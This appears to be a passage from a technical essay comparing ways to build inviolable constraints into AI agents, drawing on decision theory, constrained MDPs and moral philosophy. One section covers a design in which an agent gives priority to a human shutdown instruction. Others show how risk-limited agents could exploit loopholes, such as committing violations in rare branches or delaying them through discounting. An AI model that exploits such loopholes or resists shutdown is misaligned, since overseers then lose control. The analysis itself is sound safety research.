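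In one of their examples, the agent has four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of an unsafe event. From one of these states, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right to collect more reward.

The theorem's proof doesn't cover the case that matters most here, because it assumes that every multiplier is below 1 and the violation score's multiplier is exactly 1. The result still holds if the task multiplier is below 1 and a run that never reaches a violation counts as safe. An agent that takes one of the safest actions in every state then has the lowest possible chance of ever reaching a violation, so the first round of deletions works without discounting.

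Agents that maximize reward under a limit on expected violations have no such guarantee. They may need to randomize, and their best policy can depend on where they start. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic agents satisfy and these constrained agents violate.

### Priority for a shutdown instruction

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies lexicographic utilities to the shutdown problem. ("Non-Archimedean" means that the preferences violate continuity.) The aim is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well.

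They start by assuming that the human's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent. The agent's utility is then a sum of two parts, and they show that no such agent can be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. To solve this, they first make the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the human has asked for it and staying on is better if not. They then give following the instruction lexical priority over the task. They suggest that a language model could give its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys it, the same priority over user requests.

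Making the value depend on the instruction removes the agent's general preference for one state of the button. The infinite gap prevents a valuable enough task from outweighing the instruction. A large enough finite penalty could also prevent this, so lexical priority is worth its extra complexity only when nobody can work out how large the penalty has to be.

### Is continuity a requirement of rationality?

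Many decision theorists doubt that rationality requires continuity. If it did, a lexicographic agent would be irrational, however safe it was. Blume and colleagues report the view that theorists assume continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people behave. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, calls continuity perhaps the most technical of the axioms. McCarthy and colleagues regard independence as the essence of expected utility, and prove that lists of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy independence, even without continuity or completeness.

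They also give a less familiar reason to doubt continuity. Its several versions all rest on the intuition that a small enough chance can't matter much. Combined with independence, two of these versions imply that the agent can compare any two options. Many philosophers think that rational people can sometimes fail to compare two options. If these philosophers are right, this intuition has led to a false conclusion and deserves less trust.

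Calling the continuity axiom "technical" is misleading. In ordinary economic problems, where the outcomes are sums of money, assuming it makes little difference. Applied to an inviolable constraint, it implies that some nonzero risk of a violation is worth taking for one more unit of task value, which is what the designer wanted to deny.

The economist Armen Alchian's 1953 example of the candy bar and sudden death tests the claim. The usual defence of continuity is that people run such risks all the time, as when they cross a street for a dropped $10 bill. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, reply that this shows only that accepting a tiny risk can be reasonable. For continuity to be a requirement of rationality, refusing the risk would have to be unreasonable. There is no conclusive argument from exploitation either, because Gustafsson's argument for continuity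 in *Money-Pump Arguments* is weaker than those for the other axioms.

Refusal looks worse when the choice is repeated. Someone who turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, loses a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a decision can be reasonable on its own even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. That may be a good defense for a person who faces a single gamble, but it is much weaker for the designer of an AI system, who is choosing a policy for every gamble the system will face.

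Another argument tries to move from accepting small risks to accepting large ones. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagines a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls a dollar at a time to nothing. Continuity seems harmless between neighbouring incomes, because a good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for some risk of losing one. Temkin argued that this leads to continuity between the extremes as well. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that his proof assumes its conclusion because it relies on expected utility theory, but they give a better proof.

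The proof takes five outcomes, a to e, each worse than the one before. By continuity between neighbours, b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as some gamble between b and d, and d is as good as some gamble between c and e. Replacing c in the first gamble with its equivalent gamble, and then d with its own, gives a compound gamble that is exactly as good as b, offers nothing better than a, and sometimes ends in e. If each gamble has even odds, the chance of e is one in eight. Over a million steps the chance would be extremely small, but still above zero. Anyone who accepts the small steps therefore has to accept some risk of disaster for a slight improvement.

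One might reject the principle, implied by independence, that a prize can be replaced by another that is equally good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find that this isn't enough, because a slightly stronger assumption about small steps leads to the same conclusion without that principle. They would rather reject the assumption about small steps. Somewhere in the series, a satisfactory income becomes an unsatisfactory one, and a person may reasonably refuse to risk crossing that line for an extra dollar. The line is vague, so no particular step looks like the exception.

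Exactly where a constraint on an AI system draws the line therefore matters a great deal. The possible answers to a question might range from fully candid to plainly false, each barely more misleading than the last. A lexicographic rule against deception has to put an infinite drop in value between two adjacent answers, so the agent would sacrifice any amount of its other goals to give the first rather than the second, even though almost nobody could tell them apart.

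Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also object to lexical priority itself, because it lets the slightest loss on the first scale outweigh any gain on the second. One remedy is to allow only two values on the first scale, such as 1 for life and 0 for death, so that every loss on it is serious. A violation score works this way. But they point out that the remedy fails under risk, because a probability-weighted average of zeros and ones can take any value between 0 and 1, and the slightest difference in those averages is again decisive.

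The candy-bar example is therefore better evidence against continuity than for lexicographic priority. A person might refuse any risk of death to get a second candy bar, but keep the one they have when giving it up would only reduce an existing 5% risk of death to 4.999995%. Both choices seem sensible, but independence rules out the combination, by the same reasoning that extended Safety First from safe lotteries to risky ones. Anyone who wants an agent to make both choices has to give up independence as well as continuity.

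## Constrained optimization: forbidden actions, risk limits and shadow prices

An agent that uses constrained optimization maximizes task value over the options that meet a risk limit, so it has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. A lexicographic agent, by contrast, gives up any amount of task value for the smallest reduction in risk.

Constraints can take several forms. A menu filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation, and an expectation constraint caps the average number or severity of violations. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) also lists almost-sure constraints, which the agent must meet with probability one, and anytime constraints, which it must meet at every step, not just by the end.

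### Removing forbidden actions

A menu filter deletes every forbidden action, and the agent maximizes expected utility over the rest. Similarly, a chess program never evaluates moving a rook diagonally, however much it would gain, because that move isn't on its list of legal moves.

Forbidding actions needs no new theory. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) defines a Markov decision process so that each state has its own set of available actions. Deleting some of those actions therefore leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Among the remaining actions, the agent satisfies all four axioms and never needs to randomize, and no reward can make it take a deleted action.

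If the agent is certain what each action is, a filter leads to the same choices as a lexicographic priority with a yes-or-no top tier. Suppose an office assistant has to free up disk space but may not delete backups. It can compress old logs, for a task value of 10, or delete a backup, for a task value of 100. The filter removes the deletion from the menu, so the agent compresses the logs. A lexicographic agent keeps the deletion on the menu but also compresses the logs, because deletion has a violation score of −1 and compression has a score of 0.

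The filter and the lexicographic agent can choose differently when it is uncertain whether an action is forbidden. Suppose the assistant finds a folder that has a 2% chance of being a backup. Deleting it has an expected violation score of −0.02, so the lexicographic agent compresses the logs instead. The filter needs an extra rule to determine whether a 2% chance is enough to remove the action. Removing every action with any chance of being forbidden may leave almost none, while removing only those with a chance above 1% turns the filter into a limit on risk.

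A filter also does not account for harm that results from permitted actions, so it suits rules about the agent's actions better than rules about outcomes.

### Limits on risk

The standard model for a limit on risk is the constrained Markov decision process. Szepesvári credits much of its theory to a textbook by the mathematician Eitan Altman. The agent has one reward to maximize and one or more others that it has to keep above set levels. With a single constraint, the problem is to

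maximize T(π) subject to N(π) ≤ d

where π is a policy, T(π) is its expected task value, N(π) is its expected number of violations and d is the risk limit. Both averages cover everything that might happen from the start.

If the agent can break the constraint only once, the expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation. Otherwise the two can differ widely. A 1% chance of fifty violations and a 50% chance of one violation both average half a violation, so an expectation constraint treats them alike. A 1% cap on the probability of any violation allows the first and forbids the second. The cap also gives the agent no reason to limit the damage once a violation is certain.

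Szepesvári's version discounts the constraint as well as the reward, so an agent could meet the limit by delaying a violation instead of preventing it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation that is sure to happen 459 steps from now counts as slightly less than 0.01, which would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

Plan A is worth 10 and carries no risk, plan B is worth 12 with a 0.1% risk, and plan C is worth 100 with a 5% risk. An agent with a 1% risk limit picks B if it can't randomize.

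An agent that can randomize does better. If it picks C with probability q and B otherwise, its total risk is

0.05q + 0.001(1 − q),

which reaches 1% when q = 0.009 / 0.049, or about 18.4%. The expected task value is then 12 + 88q, or about 28.2. Mixing C with A would allow a 20% chance of C, but the result would be worth only 28.

The agent uses its whole risk allowance, and would do so even for a tiny gain. If C were worth 12.01 instead of 100, the agent would still pick it 18.4% of the time, for an expected gain of less than 0.002. This happens because the agent's objective has no penalty for violations as long as their total probability stays within the limit. A designer can fix this by adding a penalty that applies within the limit too. The agent would then take a risk only for a large enough gain, and its total risk still couldn't exceed 1%.

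Agents with few constraints need little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes, so a single limit adds at most one action. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* gives a similar result for long-run averages: the agent never has to randomize in more than M states.

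Even a little randomness may be unwelcome. When the draw selects C, the agent knowingly runs a 5% risk under a rule meant to limit risk to 1%. Szepesvári points out that randomizing is hard to justify in applications like self-driving cars, because it makes a system's decisions harder to explain and its makers harder to hold accountable. But the best policy without randomizing can be far worse, as it is here.

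### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the task value that the agent gains when the limit loosens by one small unit. Moving from B to C, each unit of extra risk brings

(100 − 12) / (0.05 − 0.001) = 88 / 0.049 ≈ 1,796

units of task value. If the designer raises the limit from 1% to 1.1%, the agent can pick C slightly more often and gains about 1.8 units.

| Risk limit | Best policy | Task value | Shadow price |
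|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | A or B, with equal chances | 11 | 2,000 |
| 1% | C 18.4% of the time, otherwise B | 28.2 | 1,796 |
| 3% | C 59.2% of the time, otherwise B | 64.1 | 1,796 |
| 10% | C | 100 | 0 |
| 1%, with C worth 1,000 | C 20% of the time, otherwise A | 208 | 19,800 |

In the last row, the agent drops plan B because B uses 0.1% of risk to gain two units over A, while the same risk used on C now gains 19.8 units. The shadow price rises to 19,800, which is C's break-even penalty against A, while the agent's total risk stays at 1%. An agent with a penalty would need one about eleven times as large as before to be this cautious.

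A risk limit fixes the amount of risk and lets its shadow price vary, whereas a penalty does the reverse. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that in learning systems, the penalty that matches a given limit depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which nobody knows in advance.

In the earlier example where a risk of p adds 100√p to task value, the shadow price grows without bound as the limit approaches zero, which is why no finite penalty was large enough. A designer can still set the limit to zero, and the agent will obey it.

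Shadow prices come from a general method called Lagrangian duality, which replaces the constraint with a price λ. For each price, the agent maximizes

T(π) − λ(N(π) − d).

A permitted policy has at most d expected violations, so the price either raises its total or leaves it unchanged. At any price, the highest total is therefore at least the best permitted task value. The dual problem is to find the price that minimizes this upper bound. With the original plans and a 1% limit, that price is 1,796 and the bound is 28.2, exactly what the randomizing agent achieves. An agent that can't randomize achieves only 12, which leaves a gap of about 16.

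In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman proves that no such gap exists under certain conditions when costs add up over time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a similar theorem for constraints on long-run averages. These results might suggest that a constrained agent is just an agent with the right penalty.

But the right penalty doesn't guarantee the right policy. At a penalty of exactly 88 / 0.049, B, C and every mixture of them score about 10.2, so the permitted mixture and always choosing C are both optimal. With a slightly higher penalty the agent always chooses B, and with a slightly lower one it always chooses C. Szepesvári explains why this is a general problem. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. If every solution to the constrained problem randomizes, then some policy that doesn't solve the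 constrained problem is also optimal under any penalty that makes one of those solutions optimal.

### Goals that no weighting of rewards can express

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that patrols two regions from a base. From the base, it must go to one of the regions. From either region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution, which is easy to find by hand, is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

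Suppose a designer tries to produce this behavior by giving a reward of 1 for each step at the base and some fixed reward for each step in each region. If both regions are worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other region, the agent goes there and never leaves. If every place is worth exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

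Their remedy is to change the rewards while the agent works. During training, the agent learns to act under many different weights. Once it is running, a simple rule raises a region's weight when the agent has spent too little time there and lowers it when the agent has spent more than enough. The agent therefore switches between policies, none of which solves the problem alone. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that task reward comes close to the best possible. In a simulation with four regions, which the agent had to watch for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

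In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that depend on how often an agent takes each action in each state, which include constrained problems. They show that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express all such goals.

Meeting a requirement on average is good enough for a patrol, because the agent can make up for lost time by staying longer later. Average requirements are much less suitable for the constraints that AI designers call inviolable. An agent that has killed someone can't make up for it by being unusually careful afterwards, even if its long-run average is within the limit.

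### How a risk limit breaks independence

Suppose the agent has to choose between A and C under the 1% limit, without randomizing. C is over the limit, so the agent picks A. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that someone will cancel the project before either plan starts, leaving no value and no risk. Choosing C then carries a total risk of 0.2 × 5% = 1%, which the limit allows. Its expected task value is 20, compared with 2 for A, so the agent switches to C.

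Independence rules out this switch, because the agent has mixed both plans with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The possible cancellation affects the choice even though the choice makes no difference if the project is cancelled. If the project goes ahead, the agent runs a 5% risk, which it would have refused if it had known the project would go ahead. Whether anyone could exploit such a reversal depends on the order in which the agent receives its offers.

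The agent's preference for randomizing also violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both. Under the 1% limit, the mixture of B and C is better than B because it has more task value, and better than C because C exceeds the limit.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a similar counterexample, assuming that the agent prefers every permitted option to every forbidden one. They also show that constrained agents can violate continuity. In the three-plan example, the agent prefers the mixture of B and C to A, and A to C. Continuity requires some gamble between that mixture and C to be better than A. But the mixture is already at the 1% limit, so any gamble that adds a further chance of C exceeds it and ranks below A.

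These violations explain why ordinary rewards can't reproduce a risk limit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that this works exactly when preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about how later events count relative to earlier ones. They accept that a risk limit can fall outside this definition of a goal.

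One can reply that independence is the wrong standard for a limit on total risk. Someone who caps the yearly chance that a dam will fail cares about the total, and may be happy for engineers to accept more risk where it does the most good. This defense is reasonable when violations can be traded off against other goals. It is weaker for a rule that an agent must follow every time, because a cap on the total lets the agent take more risk in some situations by taking less in others.

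### Where the agent starts, and what it has already risked

Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which the agent makes only one move and its average constraint score must not be negative. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns one unit of reward but lowers its constraint score by one. Starting on the right earns one unit of reward and raises the constraint score by one. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it can always move right from the left state. If it starts on the left three times in four, it has to stay there in at least two thirds of those cases. The best behavior in the left state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start on the right.

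An ordinary expected-utility maximizer has no such problem. For that agent, a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later point it can lead to. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and many planning algorithms depend on it.

The principle fails even for the three plans. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin to choose between B and C, and it lands on C. C has a 5% risk, so an agent that applied the 1% limit afresh would reject it and toss again. If the coin landed on B, the agent would also toss again, because the mixture is worth 28.2 and B only 12. The agent would keep tossing forever unless it stuck to a plan that it would no longer choose.

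Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, found that Bellman's principle can fail even if there is only one optimal policy. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. The process is equally likely to follow either of two branches. On the unlucky branch, the agent has no choices, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. On the lucky branch, it can earn $10 a step and spend no more than 5% of its time in bad states, or earn $20 a step and spend 10% of its time there. Averaged over both branches, it may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states.

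An agent that plans from the start must take $10 on the lucky branch, since taking $20 would bring the average to (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%. If it had started on the lucky branch, it would have taken the $20, because 10% is within the limit. Chong and colleagues describe the difference as an allowance that the agent has already spent. The chance of the unlucky branch has used up 7.5 of the 12.5 percentage points, even though the agent now knows it is not on that branch.

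The opposite effect is more worrying for safety. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep the chance of going broke below 30% and who might win a lottery. If the chance of winning is less than one in eleven, the best plan is to squander everything after a win, because going broke in such an unlikely case adds little to the overall risk. Similarly, an agent with a 1% limit could plan to commit a certain violation in any situation with less than a 1% chance of arising, provided that it is safe enough elsewhere. Its total risk would stay within the limit, even though the limit would not constrain it at all in those rare situations.

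Haviv preferred sample-path constraints, which require the agent to stay within the limit in every possible course of events. This rules out squandering the lottery money, but in Haviv's own example it leaves no permitted policy, because the unlucky branch exceeds the limit whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can affect, with a separate limit for each branch the agent could choose to enter. The agent could then take the $20. However, separate limits can add up if an agent gets a new allowance with every decision.

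Another approach keeps a running total of the agent's costs and includes it in the state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this with limits on expected cost, on the probability of a high cost and on the average cost of the worst outcomes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that also keeps a running total and gives a reward of minus infinity once the total exceeds the limit. That method aims to keep the agent within the limit with certainty, but it has the same flaw as other infinite penalties. The 2026 paper instead adjusts the reward by bounded amounts, which makes it possible to prove limits on the total violation during learning.

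### When nothing is permitted

If a filter removes every action, the maximization has no solution, and the agent's behavior depends on the implementation. It might crash, repeat its last action or ignore the filter. Szepesvári's definition avoids this problem by requiring at least one available action in every state.

A designer can meet that requirement by always permitting some fallback action, such as stopping or asking a human. This works well for rules about what the agent does, but if the rule is about outcomes, stopping may lead to a violation, as when a self-driving car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

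When no action is permitted, the other representations still select one, though not always a good one. An agent with a penalty takes the best-scoring option, and a lexicographic agent takes the least risky one. But if the lexicographic agent's top tier records only whether an action is forbidden, all the actions tie at −1, and the agent picks the one with the most task value, as if it had no constraint. This version therefore matches a filter only when at least one action is permitted.

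A filter that checks one action at a time can also let the agent reach a state where every available action is forbidden. If a robot is forbidden to hit the floor, for example, the filter may still let it step off a shelf, even though every later action ends with it hitting the floor. To prevent this, the designer has to work backwards, deleting every action that can lead to a state with no permitted actions. Each round of deletions may leave more states without permitted actions, so the designer repeats the process until there is nothing more to delete. If this removes every action in the starting state, no policy can guarantee that the agent will always have a permitted action.

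Limits on risk can also be impossible to meet. If C is the only plan left, a 1% limit rules it out and leaves no permitted plan. With a single limit on an expected total, checking whether any policy meets it is no harder than ordinary planning, because the designer only has to find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve and compare it with the limit. The check can be much harder if the agent may not randomize. Szepesvári shows that a method for checking whether a non-random policy can meet a given set of limits could also decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. No known method does this efficiently for all large networks.

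One method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) removes the need to guess which limits are achievable. It first finds the best safety score the agent can reach, then maximizes task reward while keeping the safety score within a small tolerance of that best score. In effect, this turns a lexicographic priority into constrained optimization with the limit set at the lowest achievable risk. If a completely safe option exists, the limit is zero, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that a zero limit and a lexicographic priority then lead to the same choice.

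The tolerance is there because Lagrangian methods usually need at least one policy that is strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition), and no policy can be safer than the safest one. Skalse and colleagues shrink the tolerance toward zero as the agent learns. A designer could instead keep it at, say, 0.1 percentage points. With all three plans available and no randomizing, the agent would then pick B over A. If C were the only plan left, it would pick C and accept the 5% risk.

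## Constraints when every action carries some risk

Plan A carried no risk, which made the three plans easy to compare, but real agents seldom have such an option. If a software assistant deletes a file, it might destroy the only copy of something important, but if it keeps the file, the disk might fill up and crash a server that a hospital depends on. When every option has some chance of violating the constraint, the rule "never violate it" doesn't determine what the agent should do.

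The same problem arises in ethics for absolutists, who hold that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose morality permits killing a skier who is trying to murder the ten, but absolutely forbids killing one who has no idea of the danger. If the person with the rifle can't tell whether the skier is innocent, the absolutist has to say how probable the skier's innocence must be before the rule forbids the shot.

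Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the same question arises for any view on which one consideration always outweighs another, whether it concerns duties or value. Huemer prefers the example of criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow killing an innocent person who threatens others, while the rule against knowingly punishing the innocent is much less controversial.

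### Three answers

An agent with zero tolerance for risk rejects any action that has any chance of violating the constraint. Huemer points out that almost any action has some chance of breaking almost any rule. For example, anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would rule out every action.

A lexicographic agent avoids this deadlock because it can always pick the least risky option, but it then does little besides minimize risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a man who won't drive even a well-maintained car to work because staying at home is slightly less likely to kill someone. Task value only breaks ties in risk, and two learned estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal. If the agent estimates one plan's risk at 0.0010001% and another's at 0.001%, it picks the second, even if the first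 is worth a million times as much and the difference in risk is only estimation error.

Zero tolerance would be easier to accept if most actions had no chance of breaking the rule. Some absolutists try to achieve this by forbidding only intentional harm. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but may be certain of not intending to kill them. Huemer doubts that people can be certain even of their own intentions. A more serious difficulty is that someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Whoever shoots the skier does this, so absolutists must still say how likely innocence has to be for the rule to forbid shooting.

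The opposite answer is to forbid only actions certain to violate the constraint. Since almost nothing is certain, the constraint would almost never apply. An agent could take a 99.9% risk of killing someone whenever the gain was large enough.

The natural compromise is a threshold. Below it, a large enough gain can justify the risk, and above it no gain can. Suppose that the threshold is 10%, and that there are two skiers on separate slopes, each about to kill a different group of ten. Each has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The rule permits shooting either one. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is

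1 − 0.92² ≈ 15.4%,

so the rule forbids shooting both. It permits each act and forbids the pair, which is known as the agglomeration objection.

Some pairs of acts are worse than either act alone. For example, if cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb, but cutting both sets it off, then each cut is fine only without the other. Huemer therefore states the principle more carefully, saying that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not the other is done, then doing both is appropriate. The wire cuts don't meet this condition, because nobody should cut the blue wire after cutting the red one. The shootings in the skier case seem to meet it, because shooting one skier changes nothing about the other.

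### Adding the risks up, or keeping them apart

One reply is that whether the second shot is permitted depends on the first, which has used up most of the permitted risk. A limit on a whole policy works this way in constrained optimization. Huemer accepts that the reply may seem plausible for two acts, but not for a long series of them. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.01%. After 1,054 convictions at that level, the chance of having punished someone innocent exceeds 10%. A country with millions of trials would have to stop punishing people almost entirely.

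It is also unclear whose risks to add up. If everyone's count, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next court. If only the agent's own count, two juries with the same evidence may need different standards of proof. With a limit of about 5%, a new jury could convict on a 95% probability of guilt, while a jury that had earlier convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99%. An AI developer that runs many copies of one model faces the same choice. If each copy has its own allowance, the chance that at least one violates the constraint can approach 100%, but if they share one allowance, a few copies can leave none for the rest.

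Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals, so each person is entitled to object only to their own risk. Each skier can object to an 8% chance of being shot while innocent, but neither skier's risk exceeds 10%, so shooting both is as acceptable as shooting either one alone.

Huemer raises two difficulties for this kind of view. The first is that two acts can each put the same person at an 8% risk, and then the original problem returns. The second is worse. Suppose that a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, along with its million innocent inhabitants. Either act would save many more lives than it took. The shot exceeds the 10% limit, but destroying a city doesn't,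 because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. The rule therefore requires the soldier to kill a million innocent people rather than run a 10.1% risk of wrongly killing one.

This reply also suits only some of the constraints AI designers want. A rule against releasing a dangerous virus is meant to protect a whole population, and a rule against disabling an off switch may not protect any particular person.

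### A threshold with a reason behind it

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option seems hard to justify.

In Tarsney's example, a person has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Let p be the probability of a promise. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, and it is worth at least 20 with probability p, compared with 1 − p for the game. Painting therefore dominates the game exactly when p is at least one half. If the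 person's team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worse than painting, the threshold falls to 0.4.

This gives a reason for the threshold, but one half is far too high for a serious constraint, since it would never rule out plan C, which has a 5% risk. Tarsney presents it only as a minimum requirement that stricter principles can add to, and notes that greater uncertainty about how good the options are can push the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. The derivation also assumes that keeping a duty is infinitely good. If not killing someone is merely neutral, a safe option dominates a risky one only when the risky one is certain to kill, so the constraint again has no practical effect.

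For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. The rule then never compares the combined risk of two shots with the threshold, so if it permits each shot, it permits both. Jackson and Smith had anticipated this proposal with a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts that as two choices if the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and its 15.4% risk is above the threshold. Whether someone may kill both skiers therefore depends on whether they could have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

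Tarsney uses a chain of cases to argue that absolutists must accept something at least this strange. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. If so, a thousand people may each do it. One person may also do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect. By this point, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 99.996%. In the next case, there is only the master button. The risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally their names are revealed. If none of these steps changes whether the act is permissible, it is permissible to kill ten named people to save 10,000.

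An absolutist has to object to one of these steps, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to object to is the step that removes the separate buttons. This is awkward for AI design, because someone who sets a single policy for a system that will face a thousand such cases is in the position of having only the master button.

### Strict priority and bounded value

Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem applies to fixed thresholds in general. Suppose a rule permits some risks and forbids others that fall short of certainty, based only on each action's own risk. In a varied enough world, it will permit or forbid the same conduct depending on whether someone describes it as many acts or as one. The rule also fails when every option is over the limit, because it forbids them all and gives no reason to prefer, for example, a 50% chance of killing someone to a 60%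 chance.

Lee-Stronach finds two rules that avoid these failures. One is strict lexicographic priority, which always permits the least risky option. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that this rule is strict, but defends it by arguing that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. If a society becomes happier by torturing a child, for example, that happiness may count for little or nothing. This argument is a good reason to disregard benefits that come from an actual wrong, but a much weaker reason to disregard the benefits of an action that has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong and will almost certainly harm nobody.

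The other rule puts an upper bound on task value. In Barrington's illustration, a killing counts as minus 10 million and all other goods together are worth at most 1,000. The agent will run small risks for large enough gains, but it will never accept a risk of killing above one in 10,000, however large the gain. This is still a penalty representation, so it keeps all four axioms. It also avoids the agglomeration objection, because the value of a second gain depends on whether the agent already has the first.

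The disadvantage appears near the ceiling. An agent that already has 990 of the 1,000 possible units can gain at most ten more, so it won't accept a risk above about one in a million, however many people it could still help. In Barrington's example, the president of a charity is about to save five million lives and can save one more by spending an extra dollar. If the value of saving lives has almost reached its ceiling, one more life can be worth less than the dollar.

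### Ignoring negligible risks

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) combines lexicographic priority with permission to ignore negligible risks. Smith values outcomes with pairs of numbers, in which deaths count first and headaches second. Under strict priority, nobody may drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, because the drive might kill someone. Smith first considers deleting every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescaling the remaining probabilities and then comparing the pairs. If the chance of killing someone is below the threshold, the drive has no expected deaths and is permissible.

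But the result depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in five million, and a person picks a pill at random from a pile of ten million to treat a friend's headache. If one pill is poisoned and the rest are painkillers, the chance of picking the poisoned pill is one in ten million, which is negligible. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance of poisoning the friend is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the person can ignore them all. If each painkiller also counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is negligible, and nothing is left to calculate with.

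Lee-Stronach earlier suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the action's most likely outcome. Smith replies that this prevents the collapse, but that dividing the outcomes differently can still change the answer.

Smith's own solution is to define negligible risks by how abnormal they are, meaning how much explanation they would need if they happened. If a sober driver in a working car kills someone on a short trip, there has to be some explanation, such as failed brakes or a sudden loss of consciousness. If someone picks at random from a pile that contains poisoned pills and gets a poisoned one, no special explanation is needed. The driver may therefore ignore the risk of death, but the person picking a pill may not, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

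Smith ranks outcomes by abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal, and gives "either X or Y" the lower of the two ranks. So however finely someone divides the results of an action, at least one of them has rank 0, and they can't all be negligible. The level of detail can still affect the answer, but Smith proves that there is always a level beyond which further division makes no difference.

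The model also weakens the defense of continuity based on the dropped $10 bill. Death is a normal result of gambling one's life for $10, whereas an accident while carefully crossing a street would need explaining. A person can therefore consistently refuse the gamble and still cross the street for the bill.

Smith concedes that an outcome can be abnormal and still quite probable, so the model could let an agent ignore a large risk. Smith suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high but leaves the problem open. For random risks, the model is as strict as zero tolerance, since no number of headaches could justify a one-in-a-billion chance of picking poison. The model would also be hard to build into a machine, because learning systems can estimate how often things happen, but somebody would have to supply the ranking of how much explanation each outcome needs.

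### Filtering and rounding expected violations

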